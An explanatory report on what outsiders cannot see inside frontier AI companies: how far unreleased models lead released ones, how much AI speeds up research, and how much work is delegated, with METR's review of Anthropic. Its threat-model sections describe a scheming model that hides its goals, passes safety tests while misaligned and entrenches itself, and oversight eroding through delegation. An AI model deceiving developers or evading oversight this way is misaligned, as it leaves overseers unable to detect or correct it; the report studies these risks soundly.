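# What outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, and how it affects judgments about catastrophic AI risk

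## What outsiders cannot see, and which AI risk scenarios depend on it

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models and also use them in-house to write software, run experiments and help build the next generation of models. Their researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. Most people who try to judge whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe work outside these companies and see mainly what the companies release. But competing accounts of how a catastrophe could happen differ most in what they imply about events before release, so the best evidence for choosing between them is inside a few companies.

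Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' comparisons. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company that built it produces none of this information, and that outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to tell them. In some other dangerous industries, companies must share information with regulators. Government inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

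Three hidden quantities matter most. The internal lead is how far a company's best unreleased model is ahead of its best released model, in months or in points on some measure of capability. The company may already be using the unreleased model internally. Research acceleration is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Delegation means handing tasks or decisions to AI. Possible measures of it are the share of work AI does, how long it runs without human steering, and how much of its output people check.

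Two measures of research acceleration are easy to confuse. AI R&D automation is AI doing the research and engineering that produces better AI. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work, so a programmer with an uplift of 2x finishes in half the time. The pace of progress is how fast model capabilities improve per year, compared with an earlier period. A large uplift in one kind of work can go with a small change in pace. Suppose coding takes half of all research time, AI makes it ten times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the former time, a speed-up of about 1.8x, and even instantaneous coding could not push it past 2x. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Whether AI research includes work that AI can't speed up much is one of the main points in dispute.

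### Four scenarios

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Examples include fast takeoff, gradual loss of control, and a model with secret goals. The main rival forecast is that change will be slow.

In a fast takeoff, AI does a growing share of AI research, the resulting better models do still more of it, and progress compounds until AI is far more capable than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a scenario in which a boost of perhaps 20% over human-only research grows to 10x, then 100x, then 1000x, because the faster research soon removes whatever was slowing it down. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more modest example. It assumes that better algorithms now cut the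 computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 each year, and supposes that AI raises the factor to 9. The paper calls this a tripling of the rate, but the pace would only double, because the company would need half a year to make what was previously a year's progress (9^0.5 = 3). Since the gains come from software, outsiders would not see the new data centres that have so far served as a signal.

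The best-known version of this scenario is *AI 2027*, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In November 2026, group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems good enough at research for a company to prefer them to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their dates because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had looked inside Anthropic and estimated its pace of progress.

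People could gradually lose control of AI by delegating work to it, even without an intelligence explosion or a hostile AI. In this scenario, companies hand over more of the work because AI does it well and because their rivals are doing the same. Toner and colleagues expect research done this way to produce fewer outputs that people can read, and to leave less time for reading them. Stix and colleagues add that human oversight could shrink step by step without anyone intending it, until people struggle to understand, audit or control the resulting systems. The case for this scenario rests more on reasoning about incentives and workloads than on measurement, and the workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme outcomes are.

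The scenario of a model with secret goals starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers call it scheming when a misaligned model pursues its goals covertly and strategically. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training by a factor of three, and the impressed developers give it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Meanwhile, it has come to treat human rules as obstacles and to seek resources for their own sake. For a long time, the project would look like a success in the company's records. Experimenters had already seen clumsy scheming in controlled tests when Stix and colleagues wrote, but the path from those tests to a model that entrenches itself in a company is hypothetical.

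The slow-change view holds that institutions determine how fast AI changes society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained ordinary technologies. In the current version of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They hold that the speed of human and organisational change will still limit how fast society changes, and that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones.

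Few of the scenarios' proponents have explicitly forecast internal lead, research acceleration and delegation, so several entries in the table are inferences from these accounts. Italics mark a prediction that two scenarios share.

| Scenario | Internal lead | Research acceleration | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Widens, as research speeds up and companies keep their best models for their own use | Moderate at first (*same as slow change*), then compounding, so that the pace of progress keeps rising | Spreads to nearly all research, including the choice of what to study |
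| Gradual loss of control | No particular size | No particular rate; a moderate one is enough | Spreads to nearly all research (*same as fast takeoff*), while people check less and less |
| Model with secret goals | No particular size (*same as gradual loss of control*) | No particular rate (*same as gradual loss of control*) | Spreads as the model earns trust (*same as gradual loss of control*) |
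| Slow change | Stays modest, since highly capable models remain widely available | High uplift on some tasks; the pace may rise (*same as early fast takeoff*) but does not keep compounding | Spreads over well-specified tasks (*same as early fast takeoff*); people keep the open-ended ones |

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), advocates of fast takeoff and of slow change report that they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps expected that, until AI can do virtually everything top human experts can, automating one part of research would leave another as the bottleneck, so research overall would speed up, but not dramatically. By November 2026 their forecasts had moved apart, and Lifland and colleagues expected automated researchers within about a year. Even so, a snapshot of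 a company where research runs somewhat faster than before and AI writes most of the code fits both scenarios.

The extent to which a company delegates research to AI is, on its own, a weak guide to whether a takeoff is under way. Toner and colleagues describe a variant they call "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. Such a company might divide work between people and AI just as a company early in a takeoff would, though the pace of progress would differ. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which progress is very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. The pace might then look like a takeoff, and an observer would have to see what work was left to people to distinguish the two. Observers therefore need to track several of the hidden quantities together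 over time.

Better data might not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that each camp's assumptions allowed it to explain away evidence against its view. People who expect slow progress can respond to a rising share of automated work by saying that the tasks automated so far are the easy ones to specify and grade, while people who expect fast progress can treat any remaining bottleneck as the next to be overcome. Toner and colleagues also warn that evidence about the most demanding research tasks, such as setting direction for a whole programme, may appear only shortly before full automation. Still, some evidence could shift the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded, in a passage that Asterisk reprints, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself recursively.

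None of the three columns does much to confirm or refute the scenario in which a model has secret goals. They do show how much harm could follow if it is true, because a scheming model with a long internal lead and wide responsibilities could do far more harm than one that answers customers' questions.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that tests timed to a model's public release come too late for dangers that arise when the model is stolen or used by the company's own staff. In April 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the primer by Stix and colleagues on the same issue.

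Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively". They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", even if customers can use it too. These are tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They include AI R&D, machine learning engineering, safety research, generating training data, evaluating models, and maintaining the core systems the company uses to build and run its models.

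OpenAI's research team used Codex, the company's publicly available coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. If the researchers used a version that customers also had, the definition by Stix and colleagues excludes this use, even though an AI was helping to make its own successor. The definition by Charnock and colleagues can exclude tools that a company uses only in-house. Meta, for example, kept TestGen-LLM, a tool built on language models, in-house and used it to extend the software tests that its engineers had written for Instagram and Facebook, which is arguably ordinary product engineering rather than a privileged task.

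The second omission matters less than the first for anyone concerned with catastrophe. Charnock and colleagues argue that a model's freedom and the controls around it matter equally whether or not the public can use the same model. They also expect companies to use nearly all their exclusive models for privileged tasks. They prefer the separate term "unreleased models" for discussing the special dangers of models that nobody outside the company can examine.

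Internal deployment can be defined broadly enough to cover all these cases, as any use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. "Unreleased" then describes only the model's availability. The internal lead concerns only unreleased models, while research acceleration and delegation depend on every model the staff use. A company that released each model on the day it was finished would have an internal lead of zero but could still have handed most of its research to AI.

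### Three layers of ignorance

Companies publish a good deal about their models. A system card describes one model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually at release. Risk reports periodically assess the risk from all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. The information the public still lacks falls into three layers, each of which would need a different remedy.

AI companies withhold some of what they know. A company can work out what share of its computing power goes to running unreleased models, which tasks it gives them and how long they run without human steering, but it may have commercial reasons to keep this from competitors. Companies can also withhold parts of outside assessments. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic was a deep-access review, an outside assessment based on internal data, staff interviews or unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating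 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted with regret that Anthropic had redacted part of the study.

Other facts leave the company but go only to regulators or chosen reviewers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that these summaries are confidential and do not include the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues note that METR had access to the strongest in-house models of four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a May 2026 risk report. Even within a single organisation, some people may have seen the evidence while others have not. Cotra works at METR, but she had not seen the unredacted text of the Anthropic review when she analysed it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Readers of such an analysis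 are relying on a judgment about evidence that neither they nor its author could fully inspect.

Finally, the company itself does not know everything about its models, and no disclosure rule can reveal what it does not know. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover many of a model's abilities, including harmful ones, by using it. They add that a test that fails to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. If progress speeds up, models may also improve faster than developers can update their tests, and a test that every new model passes no longer shows how capable those models are.

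An AI company could count and report much of the evidence about a fast takeoff or shrinking human review. A model's secret goals, however, would be mostly hidden from the company too. Both camps in the Asterisk piece expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. Companies also know only partly how much their research has accelerated. After months of work with deep access to Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate but, as Lifland and colleagues report, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x.

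## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

The internal lead is the easiest of the three hidden quantities to date, because companies sometimes publish both when their staff started using a model and when customers did. Outsiders have a harder time telling how much more the staff's model can do than the one customers have.

### From training to release

A company first pretrains a model to predict a huge body of text and other data, then post-trains it to act as an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the company intends. Engineers save snapshots along the way, and staff can begin working with an early one while training continues. Anthropic first made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Because the model had looked unusually capable during training, the company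 first spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before.

Release took longer because Anthropic ran its full set of safety tests, gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and wrote up the results in more than 200 pages, which it published on 7 April. Companies check a model less before their staff use it than before their customers do, so a lead of a few weeks can arise without anyone wanting one. Some laws can also delay release while staff carry on using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, lists duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act that a developer must meet before it puts a model on the market.

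Competition shortens the lead of unreleased models over released ones, because a company earns no sales revenue from a finished model while holding it back, and a rival may release one as good in the meantime. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris argues that OpenAI can probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it once did with GPT-4.

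Unreleased models get further ahead of released ones when companies hold them back for fear of misuse. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners, many of whom maintain important software, and restricted its use to defensive work. The company noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk, had not required this decision.

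A company may also delay releasing a model to keep an advantage over competitors, who can use a public model to do their own AI research and train their models on its outputs (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this help to rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model. Worry about misuse would also lead a company to delay, so outsiders can infer little about its motive from the delay alone.

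### The record since GPT-4

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022: pretraining ends | March 2023: release | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023: news of a project called Q* | September 2024: release | About 10 months |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025: OpenAI announces the result | No release planned for "several months" | Several months, by design |
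| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026: internal use begins | 7 April 2026: announcement, with access for selected partners | 6 weeks to the announcement; still no general release after 4 months |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026: heavy internal use | 14 August 2026: disclosure, with no plan to release | Open-ended |

These intervals start from different events. The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pretraining and include the work that made the model usable and the tests before its release. OpenAI's staff could see early on that their model was much better than anything the public had, but they did not have the finished product for all seven months.

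Shlegeris measures OpenAI's lead with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, from the earliest public mention of Q* in November 2023. OpenAI was working on the technique behind o1 by then, so it kept the important parts to itself for at least ten months. This doesn't show that a model as good as o1 existed in November 2023, and the lead in finished models was probably shorter.

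In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Outsiders knew about this ability months before they could expect to use it, but they could not find out what the model cost to run, where it failed or what else it could do.

Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with Mythos Preview. It kept the model secret for six weeks, but the model's lead over what the public could use lasted much longer. After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. Anthropic compares its models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, and Opus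 4.7 was only about 1.0 above it. The gap between the two models was four to five points, or around four months of progress at the earlier pace.

Governments and companies held back more models as 2026 went on. In June the US government used export controls to delay Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, an arrangement the company chose because of the model's powerful capabilities. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later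 version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A delay lengthens the internal lead only if work inside the company continues, and some of the 2026 delays slowed that work too. Congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had quarantined the research model at the centre of a security incident and held back its largest planned training run. Amodei also postponed Anthropic's next big training run by at least six weeks. If a company stops training while its released models stay on sale, its lead stays the same, or shrinks if it uses the time to release models it has already trained.

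### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains the best-documented case of a model that a company intends to keep for itself. It discloses two internal models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic does not expect to use Model 1 widely, inside or outside the company.

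Model 2 matters more. Staff were using it heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, generating data, and longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic found it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks but did not see a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them. That may be the only reason Model 2 is unreleased. Mowshowitz adds that it could be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic could consider it too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors.

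Anthropic compared Model 2 with Mythos 5 in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. On the AECI, Model 2 is about 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with only about a month of progress. The other comparison uses CoBench, which Lü Qian (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes as 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. Model 2's score is more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to 85%.

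Chance is unlikely to explain the CoBench result. A lead of 12.5 percentage points on 449 problems is about 56 extra problems solved. If each problem is scored as solved or unsolved, random variation would typically shift the difference between two models by about 3 points. The 4.5-point difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could more easily be noise.

The AECI draws on many kinds of test, while CoBench contains only the kind of work Anthropic's researchers do. A model that the company built for its own research could improve a great deal at that work and hardly at all elsewhere. Mowshowitz guesses that this happened, and that Anthropic did not try to give Model 2 a full range of general skills. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the risk report's statement that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others,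 and slightly more capable overall, which would fit a specialised model.

Scores on the AECI, which reflects general test performance, and CoBench, which uses Anthropic's own research problems, had already diverged before Model 2. According to Lü, Mythos 5 scored more than 1.5 points above Mythos Preview on the AECI but did no better on CoBench, and perhaps slightly worse. Model 2 then gained less over Mythos 5 on the AECI but improved greatly on CoBench. An outsider who knew only the AECI scores would have misjudged how much each model had improved on Anthropic's research problems.

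Points on different tests are not equivalent either. A test is most sensitive when a model can solve about half of its problems, because a small gain in ability then lets it solve many more. CoBench was in that range for all three models, so twelve points there could reflect a smaller improvement than twelve points on a test where models already score 85%. CoBench scores also do not translate directly into months.

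Many of the other tests are saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly everything in them. An index built from such tests can score the newest models only on the few hard tests that remain, so its estimates become less certain. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that most available tests were too easy for that model. Lü reports a wide margin of error around Model 2's 1.5 points, so the true lead on this measure could be noticeably larger or close to zero.

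Anthropic, too, is partly unsure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. It wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Mowshowitz presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared its gain with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was worth several ordinary releases. Anthropic's wording doesn't support that much. A gain smaller than that jump could still be small, and "slightly more capable" overall suggests a modest lead. The CoBench result is better evidence that the lead is larger in research than in general.

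The research lead matters more for judging whether a fast takeoff has begun, because a takeoff depends on how good the internal model is at building its successor. But outsiders can't run CoBench, look at its problems or check whether Anthropic trained Model 2 on similar ones. Lü also points out that Anthropic had a motive for publicity, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a stronger model in reserve would be a sign to investors that the company was still at the frontier. Companies may have reasons to exaggerate an internal lead as well as to hide one.

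The comparison was also out of date when it appeared. The risk report covers events up to 15 July, a month before its publication, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date.

### What a month is worth

When people describe a lead in months, they assume that a month always brings about the same amount of progress. If the pace changes, so does the meaning of the number. The conversion is simple:

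lead in months at the old pace = lead in calendar months × (new pace ÷ old pace)

Suppose a company always takes three months to get a model from first internal use to release, so its staff are three months of progress ahead of its customers. If progress becomes twice as fast and the company still takes three months, its staff will be ahead by what used to be six months of progress. To keep the gap in capability constant, the company would have to halve the time it spends on testing and preparing the release, just as its models were becoming more dangerous and harder to test.

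METR puts Anthropic's pace at 1.3x to 3x the historical rate. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about four to nine months of progress at the historical rate.

Converting a lead from points into time can also make it look smaller than it is, because the same number of points takes less time to gain when scores rise faster. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives several versions of Anthropic's calculation of how much faster its scores had been rising. In the version that splits the record at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Model 2's 1.5-point lead equals just over a month of progress at the slower rate and about 19 days at the faster one. Splitting the record at Opus 4.6 gives a recent pace of 67.4 points a year and cuts the lead to 8 days, although that rate is based on little more than the single jump to Mythos Preview. Model 2's abilities are the same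 in every case, so a report that a company is "only three weeks ahead" may describe the same gap in capability as an earlier report of a month or more.

Calendar months are still the right unit for some purposes. A legislator who needs half a year to pass a bill, or a software company that needs two months to repair its products, wants to know how much warning there will be. But estimating how much more an unreleased model can do also requires knowing how fast models are improving.

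### How much foresight insiders have

Shlegeris tried to estimate the whole advantage of being inside a frontier AI company. He compared a job at one, with access to all the private information an employee would normally get, to learning everything some months earlier than he otherwise would. He asked how many months earlier it would have to be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well. He guessed 2.5 months, which was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked. He was not very sure of this and wished that someone would do a proper survey.

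The estimate covers much more than unreleased models. Shlegeris considered information about safety work the most valuable: how companies train models to behave well, which problems come up, and how the people in charge react to them. He ranked early knowledge of model capabilities below this, and secrets about algorithms last. The estimate is also for an unusually well-connected outsider, who often talks to company researchers and hears the rumours. Someone without those contacts would gain more from the job. Even an employee sees mainly one company, which keeps some projects secret from most of its staff.

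Shlegeris settled on a small number for several reasons. Companies were releasing models soon after they finished training and testing them. Insiders had sometimes been as surprised as everyone else, for example by the public's reaction to ChatGPT or by the quality of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. And few technical secrets had turned out to matter much for safety. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google's DeepMind published them, and earlier publication would have helped outsiders forecast progress.

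He expected the advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forced companies to release faster, and then perhaps to grow a lot. If AI sped up one company's research enough to put it far ahead of its rivals, that company would be under less pressure to release anything. It could use its best models for research and sell weaker ones. Outsiders would then fall further behind at the time when each month mattered most. They might also learn less from the products the company did release, because a finished application reveals less about the underlying model than direct access does.

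*Beware delaying public deployment*, written in about June 2026, warns that delaying releases out of caution could widen the gap sooner. When a company uses one model to build a better one, the first model's goals help determine the second's. If the first model is misaligned and does most of the research, a safety test before the second model's release may come too late, because the second model may be able to pass while hiding its goals, and the company and its government may already depend on it. Holding back the release also keeps the public, independent researchers and most officials from seeing what AI can do. The paper tentatively advises delaying release only when also slowing development and internal use.

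Early release has drawbacks, some of which the author concedes. It gives attackers the same tools as defenders and helps rival companies with their research. The author judged that Mythos Preview did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and should have gone on sale soon after training. Anthropic argued for restricting it because of cyberattacks, which can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe. The author and Anthropic could therefore agree on the model's abilities and still disagree about releasing it.

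When Shlegeris wrote, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, but he could still treat it as an exception to a pattern of quick releases. Events since then have gone against his near-term forecast. Companies and the US government delayed one leading model after another, and Anthropic kept Model 2 for itself. In November, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the modest lead Anthropic described for mid-July is a poor guide to the lead at the end of the year.

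He had predicted delays once a company pulled far enough ahead to ignore the others, but no company had that large a lead. The reasons given in public for the delays were mostly cyber risk, failed alignment tests and government orders. These can hold back several competitors at once, and when the closest rivals are waiting too, competition does less to shorten the gap between unreleased and released models.

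Outsiders' knowledge of capabilities has not fallen as far behind. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use, and it described Model 2 even though it had no plan to sell it. Outsiders can learn from these accounts roughly how capable an unreleased model is, but the company chose the tests, and most outsiders cannot try the model on their own problems.

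When progress speeds up, the same lead in months also contains more progress. If an insider's view still gives 2.5 months of foresight, then at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those months contain as much progress as five months did before.

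## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies

Estimates of how much AI sped up work at Anthropic in 2026 range from less than 2x to about 12x. They differ in large part because some measure how much faster staff write code, others how much faster staff do research as a whole, and others how much faster the company's models improve. The last measure matters most for judging whether a fast takeoff has begun.

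### From faster coding to faster progress

By Amdahl's law, making coding four times faster speeds up research as a whole by much less. If coding takes half of a team's time, the whole job takes 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 times as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6 times as fast.

The effect on the pace of progress is even smaller. Models improve both because researchers find better algorithms and training methods and because companies train them with more computing power, or compute. Suppose each accounts for half of a normal year's improvement. If researchers now find improvements 1.6 times as fast and compute grows as before, models improve at 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 = 1.3 times the normal pace. A programmer at this company could therefore truthfully report working four times as fast while its models improve only 30% faster.

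When AI makes coding faster, researchers also change how they spend their time. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This could raise the benefit above what the simple formula gives, but the skipped ideas were probably not their best ones, and every extra experiment needs compute.

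The most quoted figure for coding comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Both steps of the calculation would remain even with a perfect measure of coding speed.

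### What the staff surveys showed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could automate AI research. The company's tests were no longer much help. On one of them, a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

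Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of work on the tools around it. Staff found that the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself, and thought it knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, meaning their productivity doubled. In the same report, Anthropic estimated with low confidence that the pace of progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

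A median uplift of 2x is consistent with a nearly steady pace of progress, for the reasons given above. But METR later concluded that Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025. If so, the company's models had already been improving faster for some months when Anthropic judged the pace steady.

In May 2026, METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's most basic complaint was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought there was a 45% chance of a drop-in researcher within three months gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible.

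Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

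Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up could correct only answers that overstated the risk. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic began the survey by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and asked them about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it had only summaries.

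METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. A larger survey with better answer options would not remove that problem, and METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

Even so, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied largely on outside evidence, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Evidence from public use does not exist for an unreleased model. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

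METR also objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, when partial automation could still speed up progress enormously. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, according to Brinsa. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The 12x figure also isn't directly comparable to the earlier 2x, because Anthropic asked different groups different questions about different models.

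### Anthropic's August estimate

In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the speed of research instead of individual productivity. The public version said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) pointed out that a doubling of progress is among the conditions that trigger the company's own threshold for risk from automated research.

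METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

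The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader who took it to mean 1.3x or 1.5x could not have discovered the mistake. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these numbers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after that date.

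### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

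METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models and was not given the chance. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

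Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurement that readers can follow most closely uses the AECI, Anthropic's combined index of test scores. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had before.

METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include, and from a more basic assumption that any such index requires. To turn the share of tasks a model solves into a position on a scale, the analyst has to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. A model that starts solving the hardest tasks has made a big advance only if those tasks are much harder than the rest. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate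 ranged from 1.1x (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggested the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would make its later growth look larger than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later rate look more impressive by comparison.

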